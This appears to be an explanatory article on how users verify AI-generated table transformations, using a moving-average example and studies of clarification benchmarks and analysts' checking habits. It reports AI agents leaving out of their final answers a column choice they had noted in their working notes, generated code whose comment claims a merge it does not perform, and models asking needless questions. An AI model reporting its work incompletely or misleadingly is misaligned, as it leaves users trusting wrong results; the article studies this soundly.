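# How users check AI-generated data transformations with example rows and candidate comparison

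## What does it mean to check a data transformation against what the user meant?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Much of that training text is computer code, so a person can describe a calculation in ordinary words and get back a program that carries it out. In ChatGPT, a user can upload a spreadsheet and type a request, and the system writes Python code, runs it and displays the resulting table or chart. OpenAI warns in its help page for the feature, *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, that the system may choose a method that doesn't match the user's intent on the first try. It advises users to review the code, outputs and assumptions before relying on a result.

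A data transformation is a program that turns one table into another. It might add a column, filter out rows, join two tables, or reshape a table so that the values in one column become separate columns. *PrepBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 306 realistic transformation tasks into a benchmark, a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare systems. Nearly half of the tasks take more than 100 lines of Python. A user who describes a transformation in plain language to avoid programming is poorly placed to review that much code.

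Checking a data transformation against what the user meant means comparing its output with the user's intent. The intent is the result the user wants, including choices the user did not state or had not yet thought about. The user types a request, the system turns the request into a program, and the program turns the input table into an output table. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". This gap has always existed in software, but Lahiri argues that AI makes it worse, because models write code faster than people can examine it and the code looks right even when it is wrong.

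### Three ways to fail

One small request can show how the possible failures differ. *Data Formulator* (Wang, Thompson and Lee, 2023), a paper on a charting tool of the same name, uses a table of daily temperatures in Seattle and Atlanta for 2020, with one row per city per day. A user who wants a smooth line for Seattle asks for a 7-day moving average. This replaces each day's temperature with the mean of seven neighbouring days, so the daily ups and downs partly cancel.

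The code may crash. Suppose it looks for a column named Seattle, but the table keeps both city names in a column called City. Python stops with an error message instead of returning a moving average, so the user can see that the code failed. Researchers can collect such failures automatically. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, used a language model to sort 86,726 samples of generated code that had failed to compile or had stopped with an error while running. They excluded wrong outputs because judging those requires reasoning about what the program was supposed to do.

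The code may also run but violate a clear request, which is a coding error. The temperature table lists Seattle and Atlanta on alternate rows, so a program that averages every seven consecutive rows without first selecting Seattle will mix the cities. Its first full average is 48.43, from four Seattle readings and three Atlanta ones. That number looks plausible, but anyone with the request and the table can show that it is wrong without knowing anything about the person who asked, because no sensible reading of a Seattle average includes Atlanta.

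In a misreading, the code runs and fits the words of the request but produces a table the user did not want. For example, the phrase "7-day moving average" does not specify which seven days to average. A trailing window covers a day and the six days before it, while a centred window covers a day, the three days before it and the three days after it. In a scenario that Wang and colleagues describe, an invented user named Megan types "calculate 7-day moving avg", gets trailing averages, and notices when she inspects them that she wanted centred ones. To get those, she has to specify the three days before and the three days after.

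Requests to remove duplicates can go wrong in the same way. Lahiri gives the example of removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Xu and colleagues describe a conference registration table in which some attendees appear twice. The program could keep the latest record or the one with the highest fee, and a wrong guess puts errors into the data without any warning.

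Xu and colleagues drew similar distinctions when they built their benchmark. They had one model rewrite each request to remove its ambiguity and another write code from the rewritten request. When the output didn't match the known answer, they inspected the failure and attributed it to a request that was still ambiguous, irregular input data, or a model error on a clear task. Irregular data can cause either a crash or a wrong output. For example, a user may see dates like 2024/02/14 in the first rows of a table while row 10,000 contains "February 15 2024", and a program written for the visible rows fails on that later row. Removing ambiguity from the requests raised the best model's accuracy from 54.9% to 85.3%.

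### Why only the user can settle a misreading

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) treats the user's intent as a set U of acceptable programs, since many different programs may satisfy the same user. A program is correct exactly when it belongs to U. Nobody can test this directly, because U exists only in the user's mind, and a user who does not know the programming language cannot recognise acceptable programs by reading them. Everyone else has only the user's description. Let S be the set of all programs that satisfy the description, once someone has made it precise. If the description is accurate but incomplete, S contains everything in U and other programs too. In the paper's example, a request to create a file at a certain location leaves out the file's contents, owner and permissions.

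In this picture, a coding error is a program outside S, and a misreading is a program inside S but outside U. A good enough automatic checker can catch the coding error because it has access to S, but it can't catch the misreading, because the difference between S and U is exactly what the user left out. A model that knows more about the field or the user's earlier work may well guess better, which makes misreadings rarer. Human programmers also guess from domain knowledge, but as Lahiri points out, they can hold a conversation too. The user still has to confirm the guess, which is why Lahiri writes that there is no oracle for the correctness of a specification "other than the user".

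Users may have no firm preference about a detail they leave out of a request. Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, object to research that presumes a single hidden intent for the system to uncover. Someone who asks for the average summer temperature in Copenhagen has not said which years to include, which dates count as summer, or whether to take a mean or a median. They may be content to let the system pick any reasonable option. Such a user has a large U, so fewer programs count as misreadings. Gomm and colleagues also cite Nicholas Belkin's hypothesis that people inherently cannot specify exactly what they need, because the need comes from a gap in their knowledge. A user might have no opinion about windows until a chart puts a peak on a surprising date. The user still makes the decision, but may need to see a result first.

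Researchers who want to measure misreadings in bulk cannot show every output to the person who requested it, so they treat a reference program as correct and use it to represent the user's intent. Xu and colleagues accepted a reference program only if it reproduced the published answer to the task. Scores against a reference are repeatable, but they measure agreement with one reading of the request, so a system that picks another defensible reading is marked wrong.

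### Which seven days?

The arithmetic of the moving average shows why a misreading can be so hard to see. Write x(d) for the temperature on day d. The two averages are then:

- trailing: T(d) = [x(d−6) + … + x(d)] / 7
- centred: C(d) = [x(d−3) + … + x(d+3)] / 7

It follows that C(d) = T(d+3). The centred average for any day is the trailing average for three days later.

Seattle's temperatures for the first five days of 2020 are 51, 45, 48, 47 and 44 degrees Fahrenheit. The table in the paper by Wang and colleagues gives a centred seven-day average of 47.2857 for 4 January and 46.4286 for 5 January. The temperatures therefore add up to 331 degrees for 1 to 7 January and 325 for 2 to 8 January. The second sum leaves out the 51 of 1 January and is six lower, so 8 January must have been 45. A trailing seven-day average gives the same two numbers three days later, on 7 and 8 January.

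| Date | Seattle (°F) | Centred | Trailing, all seven days required | Trailing, over the days available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 51 | empty | empty | 51 |
| 2 January | 45 | empty | empty | 48 |
| 3 January | 48 | empty | empty | 48 |
| 4 January | 47 | 47.2857 | empty | 47.75 |
| 5 January | 44 | 46.4286 | empty | 47 |
| 7 January | not printed | not printed | 47.2857 | 47.2857 |
| 8 January | 45 (derived) | not printed | 46.4286 | 46.4286 |

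The 366 days of 2020 contain 360 complete windows, and both methods average all of them. Leaving the edges aside, the centred and trailing columns therefore have the same minimum, maximum and histogram, and neither contains an odd value. They differ only in the date attached to each number, so both will look equally plausible to a user who does not already know which date each number belongs to.

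The last column of the table comes from another choice that the request leaves open. According to *Windowing operations*, a chapter in the user guide for pandas, a Python library for working with tables, a window ends at the current row by default, and a setting centres it there instead. A window of seven rows gives an empty value unless all seven hold data, while a window of seven days, defined by dates, needs only one day of data. So a trailing average leaves the first six days blank if the code has `7`, but starts at 51 on 1 January and reaches 47.75 on the 4th if it has `'7D'`. The two versions agree from 7 January onwards, provided no day is missing.

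British health statistics have used both placements of the window, and neither is a mistake in itself. In *COVID-19 rate per 100,000 people*, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) defines the rolling average for a date as covering the seven days up to and including it. The UK government (2021), in slides for a press conference on 15 November 2021, plotted its average on the middle day of each seven-day period. The same slides date the first peak in deaths, by the highest 7-day average, to 10 April 2020. If that date follows the slides' plotting rule, a trailing average would put the same peak on 13 April.

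### The ends of the table

Megan's corrected request makes clear how to calculate the average for most of the year, but not for the last three days. A centred average for 31 December needs the first three days of January 2021, and the table stops at the end of 2020. A program could leave the cell empty, average the days it has, or fetch the missing days from elsewhere. Unstated handling of edge cases like this was the most frequent kind of ambiguity that Xu and colleagues found in their benchmark.

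Wang and colleagues explain that the first three days in their column of centred averages are empty for lack of data. The last three days should be empty for the same reason, and the pandas settings they print would leave them empty. But the published table shows averages of 30.5714 for 30 December and 24.2857 for 31 December, when the actual temperatures were 42 and 48.

The calculation most likely added up the days it had and still divided by seven. This is an inference from the printed numbers, which fit it closely. Multiplied by seven, the two averages give sums of 214 and 170. A centred window on 30 December has five days left in the table, 27 to 31 December, and one on 31 December has four. The difference between the sums, 44, would then be the temperature on 27 December. Subtracting the two known temperatures, 42 and 48, from 170 leaves 80 for 28 and 29 December, an average of 40 degrees.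 These are all ordinary winter temperatures for Seattle. Dividing by the correct number of days would have given averages of 42.8 and 42.5.

The two alternatives fail because they require implausible temperatures. If the window had been trailing, 24 December would have had to be 92 degrees for the sum to fall by 44 when that day dropped out and a 48-degree day entered. If the four-day sum were really a seven-day sum, the five days other than 30 and 31 December would have averaged 16 degrees. The mean temperature at Seattle-Tacoma airport that December was 44.4 °F, 3.8 degrees above normal, according to the Office of the Washington State Climatologist's *January 2021 Report and Outlook* (2021).

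This mistake is easy to make in code. Wang and colleagues' tool has a model write short functions in TypeScript, where slicing past the end of a list returns a shorter list instead of an error. A function that slices out the window, sums it and always divides by seven would produce the printed values, though the column may have come from the pandas line beside it instead.

The slip is also hard to assign to one kind of failure. The request doesn't say what to do at the edge, where an empty cell and a four-day average are both defensible. Dividing a four-day sum by seven does not give an average of anything, so it is a coding error in a case the user left unspecified. It probably affects three of the 366 rows. Someone who checked the top of the column, or a few days in June, would have found nothing wrong.

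### Kinds of check

Users who cannot read a program can often still say what a particular row should contain, and many checks rely on this. The simplest checks need no special tool. The user works out a few values by hand, looks over the output, or tries to follow the code. A user can also supply an example row, which is an input with its desired output, and the system can then keep only consistent programs, those that reproduce every example row so far. Programming by example generates the program itself from example rows instead of from a description or hand-written code. A system can also generate several candidate programs for the same request and show their results side by side. A tool can then search for a distinguishing row, an input on which candidates give different outputs, and ask the user which output is right. For the moving average, 4 January with its neighbouring days is such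 an input, since the three methods in the table above give 47.2857, an empty cell and 47.75. The system can also ask a clarifying question, before or after it writes the code, about a choice the request left open. When a few rows of output are not enough to judge the result, a tool can show the intermediate steps of the calculation or unusual cases such as the last three days of December.

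## What do AI systems misread, and do they ask when a request is unclear?

When a request leaves a choice open, a system can avoid misreading it by asking before it writes any code. To measure how often models ask, researchers need requests whose open choices they already know and a user who can answer questions about those choices. PrepBench, a benchmark by Xu and colleagues, provides both. Its tasks come from Preppin' Data, a weekly series of exercises for users of Tableau Prep, a visual data preparation tool. Each exercise has input tables, written instructions and a published answer.

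An AI agent wrote a program for each task and revised it whenever the output differed from the published answer. The agent's programs matched the published answer for 57.3% of the tasks, and the researchers debugged the rest by hand. GPT-5.1 then wrote an unambiguous version of each request, using the finished program as a guide. The researchers compared this version with the original and recorded, for each ambiguity, the unclear words, the clarified words and the lines of the program that implement the clarified words.

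Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, plays the user. When the tested model's question matches a recorded ambiguity, DeepSeek-V3.2 replies with the recorded resolution, such as keeping the latest record for each attendee. When a reasonable question matches none, it answers from the reference program. It refuses to provide the finished table or the whole solution. The tested model may ask up to 2.5 questions per recorded ambiguity before it has to write code.

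### The choices that requests leave open

In PrepBench, 48.5% of the ambiguities concern cases that a stated rule does not settle. Suppose shipping costs $5 for fragile items and $3 for orders of $100 or more. The rule then gives no shipping price for a sturdy $60 order and two conflicting prices for a fragile $150 order. Another 34.7% concern terms the request does not define. An "average price" may or may not weight each price by quantity sold, and "recent records" has no cut-off date. A request for a seven-day average can contain both kinds of ambiguity, since it may not define which seven days to average or settle how to treat the last three days of the year. The remaining 16.8% concern the data itself, such as whether "sales" refers to a column of amounts or counts.

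Hu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Asking but Missing*, started from wrong programs instead of unclear requests. They define an execution decision as a choice in the code that changes the result on at least one dataset fitting the table's description. Choosing between a trailing and a centred window is an execution decision, but choosing a variable name is not. A decision is underspecified when it isn't settled by the user's question, the description of the tables with sample values, or any background knowledge that comes with the task.

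Their tasks come from BIRD-Pandas, a benchmark of 1,534 questions about 11 databases, each with a reference program in pandas. They collected wrong programs from Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then compared each wrong program with its reference program and described every difference in logic, without being given a list of categories. Fixed rules sorted the 2,730 differences into seven kinds.

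| What the two programs did differently | Share of discrepancies | Of these, no clue in the input |
|---|---|---|
| How to calculate a value | 23.7% | 38.8% |
| Which rows to include | 17.5% | 30.7% |
| Which table, column or value to use | 14.6% | 32.7% |
| Which columns and how many rows to return | 13.7% | 55.1% |
| How to represent values | 12.1% | 23.3% |
| How to relate tables or records | 12.1% | 35.8% |
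| What to do about missing values, division by zero or no match | 6.3% | 81.3% |
| All discrepancies | 100% | 39.1% |

In 44.2% of cases, the model's program left out something that the reference program does, and in 32.2% it did something else in its place. When asked which user had the fewest views, one model returned the first user it found, while the reference program returns every user tied for the fewest. Some discrepancies are coding errors. For a question about the number of active and closed schools in Alpine, for example, the program ignored the column that records each school's status. The input states the decision explicitly in 12% to 18% of discrepancies, depending on the model.

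Edge cases look rarer here than in PrepBench, but the two studies count different things. Xu and colleagues counted every ambiguity in a request, whether or not any model went wrong on it, and their figure includes conflicting rules. Hu and colleagues counted only differences in programs that had already failed. The right-hand column of their table shows that when a program mishandles a missing value or an empty result, the input usually contained no information about how to handle it.

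Requests for charts leave open choices about appearance as well as data. DS-1000 is a collection of programming problems that its creators describe as unambiguous. For *Identifying & Interactively Refining Ambiguous User Goals for Data Visualization Code Generation*, İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025) read 155 of its plotting questions and judged 57% of them ambiguous, though two annotators agreed only moderately when they labelled the same 25 questions. Nearly three quarters of the ambiguous questions left out a detail that the reference code sets, such as the size of a marker or the position of a legend. A user who doesn't mention the legend may well not care where it goes.

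Other charting choices change what a reader would conclude. For example, the request "Show enrollment" in *RSIV-Harness* (2026) could mean a count of students or a rate. *DV-World* (2026) includes requests with vague time spans and measures that need an unstated formula, and it lets the tested system ask a simulated user about them. *VisInteract* (2026) makes 1,098 charting requests imperfect by changing only their wording. Annotators checked that each still sounded like something a non-technical person would type.

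### How much accuracy does ambiguity cost?

The PrepBench paper's introduction reports that the best model, GPT-5.1-Codex, scored 54.9%, and 85.3% when requests were unambiguous, a gain of about 30 points. A later section reports a gain of 56 points, but from a different starting point. The model could ask a simulated user questions when it scored 54.9%, whereas the 56-point gain compares requests rewritten to be unambiguous with the original requests when the model could not ask questions.

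| Request given to GPT-5.1-Codex | Could it ask questions? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | about 29% (85.3 minus 56) |
| Original | Yes | 54.9% |
| Rewritten to remove ambiguity | No | 85.3% |

Asking questions recovered about 25 of the 56 points lost to ambiguity. Across all ten models, rewriting the request added 27 to 56 points, and asking questions added 4 to 28.

GPT-5.1-Codex's 85.3% is probably a little inflated, because Xu and colleagues revised the rewrites until ambiguity no longer caused that model to fail. They acknowledge that models from the same family as the ones used in construction may have an advantage. The next best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 74.8% on the rewritten requests. On the original requests with questions allowed, it almost tied with GPT-5.1-Codex, at 53.3%.

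Rewriting helped most when a request used an undefined concept or contained conflicting rules. It helped less when a request was vague about columns, because a model can often work out the right column from its name and contents.

### The questions models do not ask

Xu and colleagues score a model's questions on precision and recall. Precision is the number of recorded ambiguities the questions address, divided by the number of questions. Recall is that number divided by the total number of recorded ambiguities. For example, if a model asks six questions that address two of a request's four recorded ambiguities, its precision is 2/6 and its recall is 2/4. The combined score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 40%. The ten models' combined scores ranged from 34.5% to 51.4%. These scores may be slightly too low, because a sensible question about an unrecorded ambiguity counts as a miss.

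Asking more questions did not reliably improve accuracy more. DevStral 2 used over 95% of the questions it was allowed and gained 20 points of accuracy, while GPT-5.1-Codex used about 60% and gained 25. Models were best at detecting undefined averages and totals, which is mildly encouraging for moving averages. They were worst at detecting that a request did not say which fields should link two tables, and tended to treat their own way of joining the tables as the one the user intended.

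A low score of this kind could mean that a model asked the wrong questions or that it misused the answers. Hu and colleagues separated these possibilities by splitting the work into three phases. First, without writing any code, the model lists the decisions it considers open and the assumption it would otherwise make for each, then turns each decision into a question. Next, it receives answers. A query on the table answers questions of fact, and Qwen3-Max, which can see the reference program, gives plain-language answers to questions about rules and methods. Finally, the model writes its program from the original input, its questions and the answers.

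All twelve models improved. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 72.4% to 81.7%, Qwen3.6-27B from 59.9% to 77.8%, and GPT-5.4-mini from 37.9% to 66.4%. Gemini changed 210 answers from wrong to right and 67 from right to wrong, for a net gain of 143 questions.

However, the instructions for the first phase helped the models ask questions by telling them to look for open decisions in five areas: the data, the rules for including records, the method, the form of the result, and edge cases. Hu and colleagues had derived these areas from failures on the same benchmark. When they told GPT-5.4-mini to ask questions but left out the list, it reached only 48.4%. A user who tells a chatbot to ask about anything unclear should expect a gain closer to that smaller one.

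For four of the models, Hu and colleagues traced each remaining failure to the earliest phase at which the deciding choice was missing. The model had never asked about that choice in 38.6% of failures for Qwen3-Max, 62.4% for Qwen3.6-27B, 67.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 72.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An AI system assigned these labels, and human annotators agreed with it on 101 of the 120 failures they checked. The method slightly favours the first phase because a failure with several causes is counted only under the earliest.

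One of these failures involved a question about which school in Contra Costa had the highest number of test takers. Qwen3.6-27B asked which column identifies the county, how to break ties, which name column to display, and what to do if the number of test takers is missing, and it followed the answers it received. But the table also contains summary rows that add up several schools and have no school name, and one of those rows had the highest number. The model's program therefore returned an empty value, while the reference program returns Dougherty Valley High. A user would notice the blank, but if the summary row had carried a name, such as the district's, the wrong answer would have looked like any other.

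On the requests that the four models still got wrong, their questions covered 75% of the decisions that the reference programs depended on. Coverage fell to 43% for decisions with no clue anywhere in the input. Most of the questions they did ask (84%) concerned a decision in the reference program, so the models failed mainly by leaving out questions they needed to ask. Coverage over all requests is presumably higher.

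Missing details are harder for a model to detect than ambiguous words. If a request mentions "top districts", the model can ask what "top" means. But when a request doesn't say how to handle ties, no word in it points to the problem, so the model has to consider that two districts could have the same total.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since these tests, but more accurate models may still fail to ask when a request is unclear. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of the twelve models, but of the four that Hu and colleagues examined, it had the largest share of failures from decisions it hadn't asked about. Four models are too few to show a trend. Qwen3-Max, which tended to ask more questions than Gemini, had 156 such failures to Gemini's 203.

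### Why asking the same model again may not help

A system can check whether a request is unclear by generating several candidate programs from it and comparing them. If some compute a trailing average and others a centred one, the request was probably unclear, and the system can ask the user. The request may still be unclear even if all of them compute a trailing average.

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) shows why repeated runs of a model can agree even when a request is unclear. Each run is a draw from the same probability distribution. If a model follows one reading with probability q, then k independent runs all follow that reading with probability q^k. For q = 0.95 and k = 10 this is about 0.60, so the user would see all ten programs agree in about six cases out of ten. The agreement reflects how strongly the model favours one reading. Other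 people, including the person who typed the request, may find a different reading just as natural.

Extra runs add confidence slowly. After ten identical results, a user can be 95% confident only that the chance of a different result on the next run is below about 26%. Getting that limit below 1% takes about 300 identical results.

Richter and Papadakis tested this on short Python problems, not on tables. One problem asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the tests required the largest whole number. The researchers then used versions of MBPP, a standard set of such problems, whose descriptions other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. All ten programs that a model wrote for a problem behaved identically on 50% to 73% of these flawed problems, depending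 on the model and the kind of flaw. All ten of GPT-4.1-mini's programs were wrong in the same way on 23% of the ambiguous problems and 32% of the incomplete ones.

They also tried a method that asks a question only when the sampled programs disagree. Another model, which knew the intended result, answered the questions. Accuracy on the ambiguous problems rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, still well below the 75.8% that GPT-4.1-mini reached on the original descriptions. The procedure stops once the programs agree, so in the other 48.7% of cases it ended in agreement on a wrong program. The questions can only be about differences between the sampled programs. If every program averages the wrong seven days and they differ only in how they treat a blank cell, the user is asked about blank cells but not about the days.

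Examples in the request seem to prevent some of this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 35.7 points on the ambiguous MBPP problems but only 5.0 on underspecified versions of HumanEval, another set of Python problems. HumanEval's descriptions include sample inputs with their outputs, and Richter and Papadakis attribute the smaller loss partly to those samples. The comparison is imperfect because different researchers made the two sets unclear in different ways.

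### Asking too little and asking too much

Without special instructions, current models mostly guess when a request is unclear. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and two smaller models on ambiguous questions, including database queries and requests for charts. On the charting requests, GPT-5.4 made 1.16 wrong assumptions per conversation and asked almost no questions.

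The test's design partly explains this. Dutta and colleagues turned each charting request into about three test cases, each with a different reading as the one the user wanted. A model that always commits to a single reading can be right straight away in at most a third of the cases. GPT-5.4 completed 19.9% of these conversations without a wrong assumption or a wasted question.

Telling GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected ambiguity had different effects on charts and database queries. On charts, wrong assumptions fell to 0.73 per conversation and the share of clean conversations rose to 29.6%. On database queries, wrong assumptions fell from 0.89 to 0.34 per conversation, but the model repeated questions or asked about things that did not matter, and the share of clean conversations fell from 36.0% to 17.4%. Typical unnecessary questions included whether to sum, average or count when the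 request already implied the answer, and whether the user really wanted that type of chart. A more careful prompt, based on patterns of mistakes in 600 conversations, did better on both tasks, with 32.0% clean conversations for charts and 44.8% for database queries.

GPT-5.4's choice of approach hardly changed final accuracy on the charting requests and changed it by about seven points on the database queries. These results may understate the harm of guessing, because the simulated user inspects every proposed answer and corrects each wrong assumption. A real user who receives a trailing average may not notice the mistake and may keep the wrong column in the spreadsheet.

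*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents without a user to correct them. It gave the agents tables from prediction contests and hid which column to predict. In a bike-rental task, for example, the column of rental counts was renamed "val_1", an artificial column called "val_2" with the same distribution of values was added, and the agent was told to "predict value". Five agents, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the wrong column in 39% to 63% of the 51 tasks; random guessing would be wrong half the time. More importantly, the agents mentioned the choice in at most 4% of their final answers, even though they sometimes acknowledged it in their working notes.

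When Stoisser and colleagues let each agent ask one question before it started, GPT-5.4 chose the intended column in 71% of tasks instead of 27%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 96% instead of 55%. Whether an agent asked depended heavily on its instructions and on what was missing. When told to ask sparingly, Gemini asked in 94% of the tasks with two candidate columns and in none of the clear ones. GPT-5.4, given the same instruction, never asked in a separate set of tasks where the researchers had removed the measure of success. An agent can see two candidate columns in the table, but it can notice that the measure of success is missing only if it expects the instructions to include one.

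A model's conversational style also affects its accuracy. İnan and colleagues had GPT-4o play both the programmer and the person who wants the chart. A cooperative style, in which the programmer tries to infer what the other person has in mind, raised accuracy from 68.4% to 79.4%. Accuracy was 75.2% when the simulated person could see only the intended chart and not its code. A style focused on finding the implicit question behind each instruction reduced accuracy to 66.3%.

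### When the reference program is not what the user wants

A reference program represents one reading of a request, so it also determines which questions count as worth asking. Hu and colleagues count a decision as underspecified when the reference program takes an option that the input does not state. In the question about the user with the lowest number of views, a model that returns only one of the tied users therefore counts as wrong, and a model that did not ask about ties counts as having missed a decision. But the person asking might have wanted any one example, in which case the answer was fine and a question about ties would have wasted time. The 43% coverage figure therefore doesn't measure how often models overlook something that a user would care about.

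The simulated users can also answer every reasonable question, because the reference program had to do something in every case. A real user may misunderstand the question or not have an answer yet. One reason to show the user a row with two possible outputs, rather than ask in words, is that they don't have to understand the choice in the abstract.

Dutta and colleagues partly address the problem by defining a simulated user who has a short list of preferences and accepts any reasonable assumption about everything else. If a model asks about something outside the list, the user tells it to use its best judgment. Stoisser and colleagues call the intended column a scoring convention and say that an agent should not be expected to recover it from an input that does not identify it. They want the agent to recognise that the choice is open and ask. This is a fairer test of an assistant than checking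 whether it matches a hidden answer, though researchers must still decide which choices the assistant should ask about.

A rewritten request may still be ambiguous even if a model reproduces the published answer from it, because the model may have guessed a choice that the rewrite left open. Xu and colleagues say their check does not prove that a rewrite is free of ambiguity.

### Learning a user's habits

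An assistant could avoid many questions by remembering users' earlier answers. An analyst who always wants duplicates resolved by the latest record should not have to say so every week. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the creators of PrepBench) tested whether models can learn such preferences. One example is a user who always uses "normalize" to mean converting values to z-scores, which measure distance from the mean in standard deviations. An assistant that doesn't know this may rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 instead.

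The researchers invented users who consistently left out details in particular ways, and generated 600 coding conversations for them. Each tested model saw five finished conversations with a user, then received a new, ambiguous request from that user. The tasks were general Python problems, not table transformations. The twelve models included GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, which are newer than the models in the other studies here.

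The history mostly helped models solve tasks in fewer replies. Averaged over the twelve models, the share of tasks solved in the first reply rose by 15.6 percentage points, while the share solved within eight replies rose by 6.8. Claude Opus 4.8 improved most on first replies, from 24.3% to 60.3%.

Much of this gain may have little to do with the individual user. GPT-5.5 solved 31.0% of tasks in its first reply when given the user's own history, 29.0% when given other users' conversations, and 2.3% with no history. It had apparently learned what this kind of task usually requires. The user's own history mattered more for GLM-5.2, which solved 46.7% with it and 34.7% with other users' conversations.

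The invented users never changed their habits, so their preferences were easier to learn than those of real users. Someone who uses trailing averages in a weekly report may want centred averages in a chart of seasonal patterns, but an assistant that had learned the habit would use trailing averages there too, without asking. Xu and colleagues suggest in the PrepBench paper that a stored preference should specify which tables and operations it applies to and when the system should ask again.

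## How do people check generated transformations without special tools?

A user who gets a transformed table from a chatbot can usually check it using the original table, the result, the code, and a plain-language explanation of the code. O'Brien (2025), in *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, asked 14 researchers at a large American university how they decide whether generated code is acceptable. Eleven said they run it and inspect the output, for example by looking over the values or checking a table's size and shape. Five said they read the code line by line, and four used the model's explanation. Only two mentioned testing their code. Most were confident that they could catch mistakes.

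These accounts are self-reported, and people may check less thoroughly than they think. O'Brien also collected chat logs from ten of the researchers and found mistakes in the logs that the researchers had missed.

### A smoothing window twice as long as intended

One of the researchers, a doctoral student in psychology, asked ChatGPT for a program to carry out the signal-processing steps in a scientific paper's methods section. The program had to rectify a signal (make its negative values positive), smooth it over a window of a set length, and remove duplicate events that fell close together. ChatGPT wrote about 40 lines of code that ran, but the smoothing window was twice the intended length, and the lines under the comment "merge close bursts" did not merge anything. The student accepted the program and noticed nothing unusual until O'Brien asked about it.

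Both mistakes are coding errors, but they are hard to see in the output. Suppose one day is 14 degrees hotter than the days around it. That day raises a seven-day moving average by 2 degrees for seven days, and a 14-day average by 1 degree for 14 days. Both charts show a smooth line with a low bump. The longer window only makes the line a little smoother, which looks normal for a moving average.

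The student usually read code by pasting it into an editor, renaming the variables, and quickly checking that parts such as an if statement made sense. That would not have helped much either, because a quick check can confirm that the program has a smoothing step but not that the number inside it is right. The comment also made it look as if the program removed duplicates.

Another researcher in the study asked ChatGPT to add a feature to a camera-control script of about 250 lines. The new version left out the lines that turned the cameras on. The researcher discovered this the next day because there was no data from the night, which is much easier to notice than a curve that is slightly too smooth.

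O'Brien found several missed errors in a limited set of logs, which suggests that they are not rare. However, O'Brien did not set out to look for them and does not estimate how common they are.

### What a quick look can catch

Spreadsheet users also commonly judge a result by glancing over it, or "eyeballing" it. In *GridBook*, Srinivasa Ragavan, Hou and colleagues had 20 data analysts try a system that lets people write spreadsheet formulas in ordinary language. O'Brien reports that the users who eyeballed results tended to be overconfident. One accepted a summary table because it had the right shape, even though its numbers were wrong.

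*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites research from before language models in which spreadsheet users were far more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a correct one. Just seeing the spreadsheet produce values made them more confident in it. People still usually check results by eye. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026), people who programmed maps judged correctness mainly by looking at the map, whichever version of the system they used, and this was not always enough. Those who worked only through written requests also struggled to assess the large amount of code they got back.

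Chopra, Singha and colleagues (2023), in *Conversational Challenges in AI-Powered Data Science*, recorded what people did instead of relying on their descriptions. They watched 14 professional data scientists use ChatGPT on a table of emergency calls in New York. The participants copied ChatGPT's code into their own notebooks, ran it there, and then did some of the following:

| Check | Times observed |
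|---|---|
| Look at a summary of a column, such as its data type | 13 |
| Print the table | 12 |
| Print the newly created column or columns | 12 |
| Look at a chart | 9 |
| Try the code on a single cell first | 4 |

Some participants also counted how often each value occurred and looked for missing values. On average, participants spent only 24 seconds checking the code, compared with 302 seconds writing prompts and 57 seconds adapting the code. These appear to be totals for a whole session of three or four tasks, judging by the times the paper gives for each task.

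One task shows what users can miss with such short checks. Participants had to split a column with entries like "Brooklyn; K7; 11211" into a borough, a dispatch area and a zip code. Some entries, such as "Manhattan; M3", had no zip code. Some versions of ChatGPT's code crashed on these entries, which alerted the user. When the code ran without an error, participants never discovered that the new zip code column had gaps. Chopra and colleagues list 11 of the 14 participants under this outcome. The code had split the entries correctly, but anyone who then counted calls by zip code would have left some out without knowing it.

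The same checks would do little to distinguish a trailing average from a centred one, since the two columns hold the same numbers on different dates. Counting the blanks doesn't help either, because each column of Seattle averages for 2020 has six if both programs require all seven days. The trailing column has all six at the top, while the centred column has three at the top and three at the bottom.

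In the first five printed rows, the trailing column is all blank, while the centred one has three blanks followed by two averages. But the user sees only one of these columns, and has to know how many blanks there should be.

In a later survey, data scientists were divided on whether ChatGPT's code is easy to verify (48%). Their answers reflect how hard they find checking, not how often their checks work.

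### From the procedure to the data

People check more carefully when checking is their only task. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) gave AI-generated analyses to 22 employees of a large software company who regularly work with data. More than half were at most "somewhat comfortable" with programming.

The researchers built a design probe, a prototype used to observe how people behave rather than to test a product. One side of the screen showed the request and the AI's explanation, with buttons that revealed the code. The other side showed the original table, the result and the tables from the steps in between. Participants could sort and filter each table, which had a chart and basic statistics for every column. Most chatbots show less than this, so participants had more information to work with than an ordinary user. However,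 they could not ask the AI follow-up questions.

The ten main tasks paired real requests from data scientists with code and explanations from an early version of ChatGPT's data analysis feature. Eight of the ten answers were wrong. Participants imagined an intern who had typed the request and did not know whether to trust the answer. They could read a fuller description of the analysis's goal, which stood in for the user's intent. They knew that the AI might have misinterpreted the request, and they had practised on a task that contained an error.

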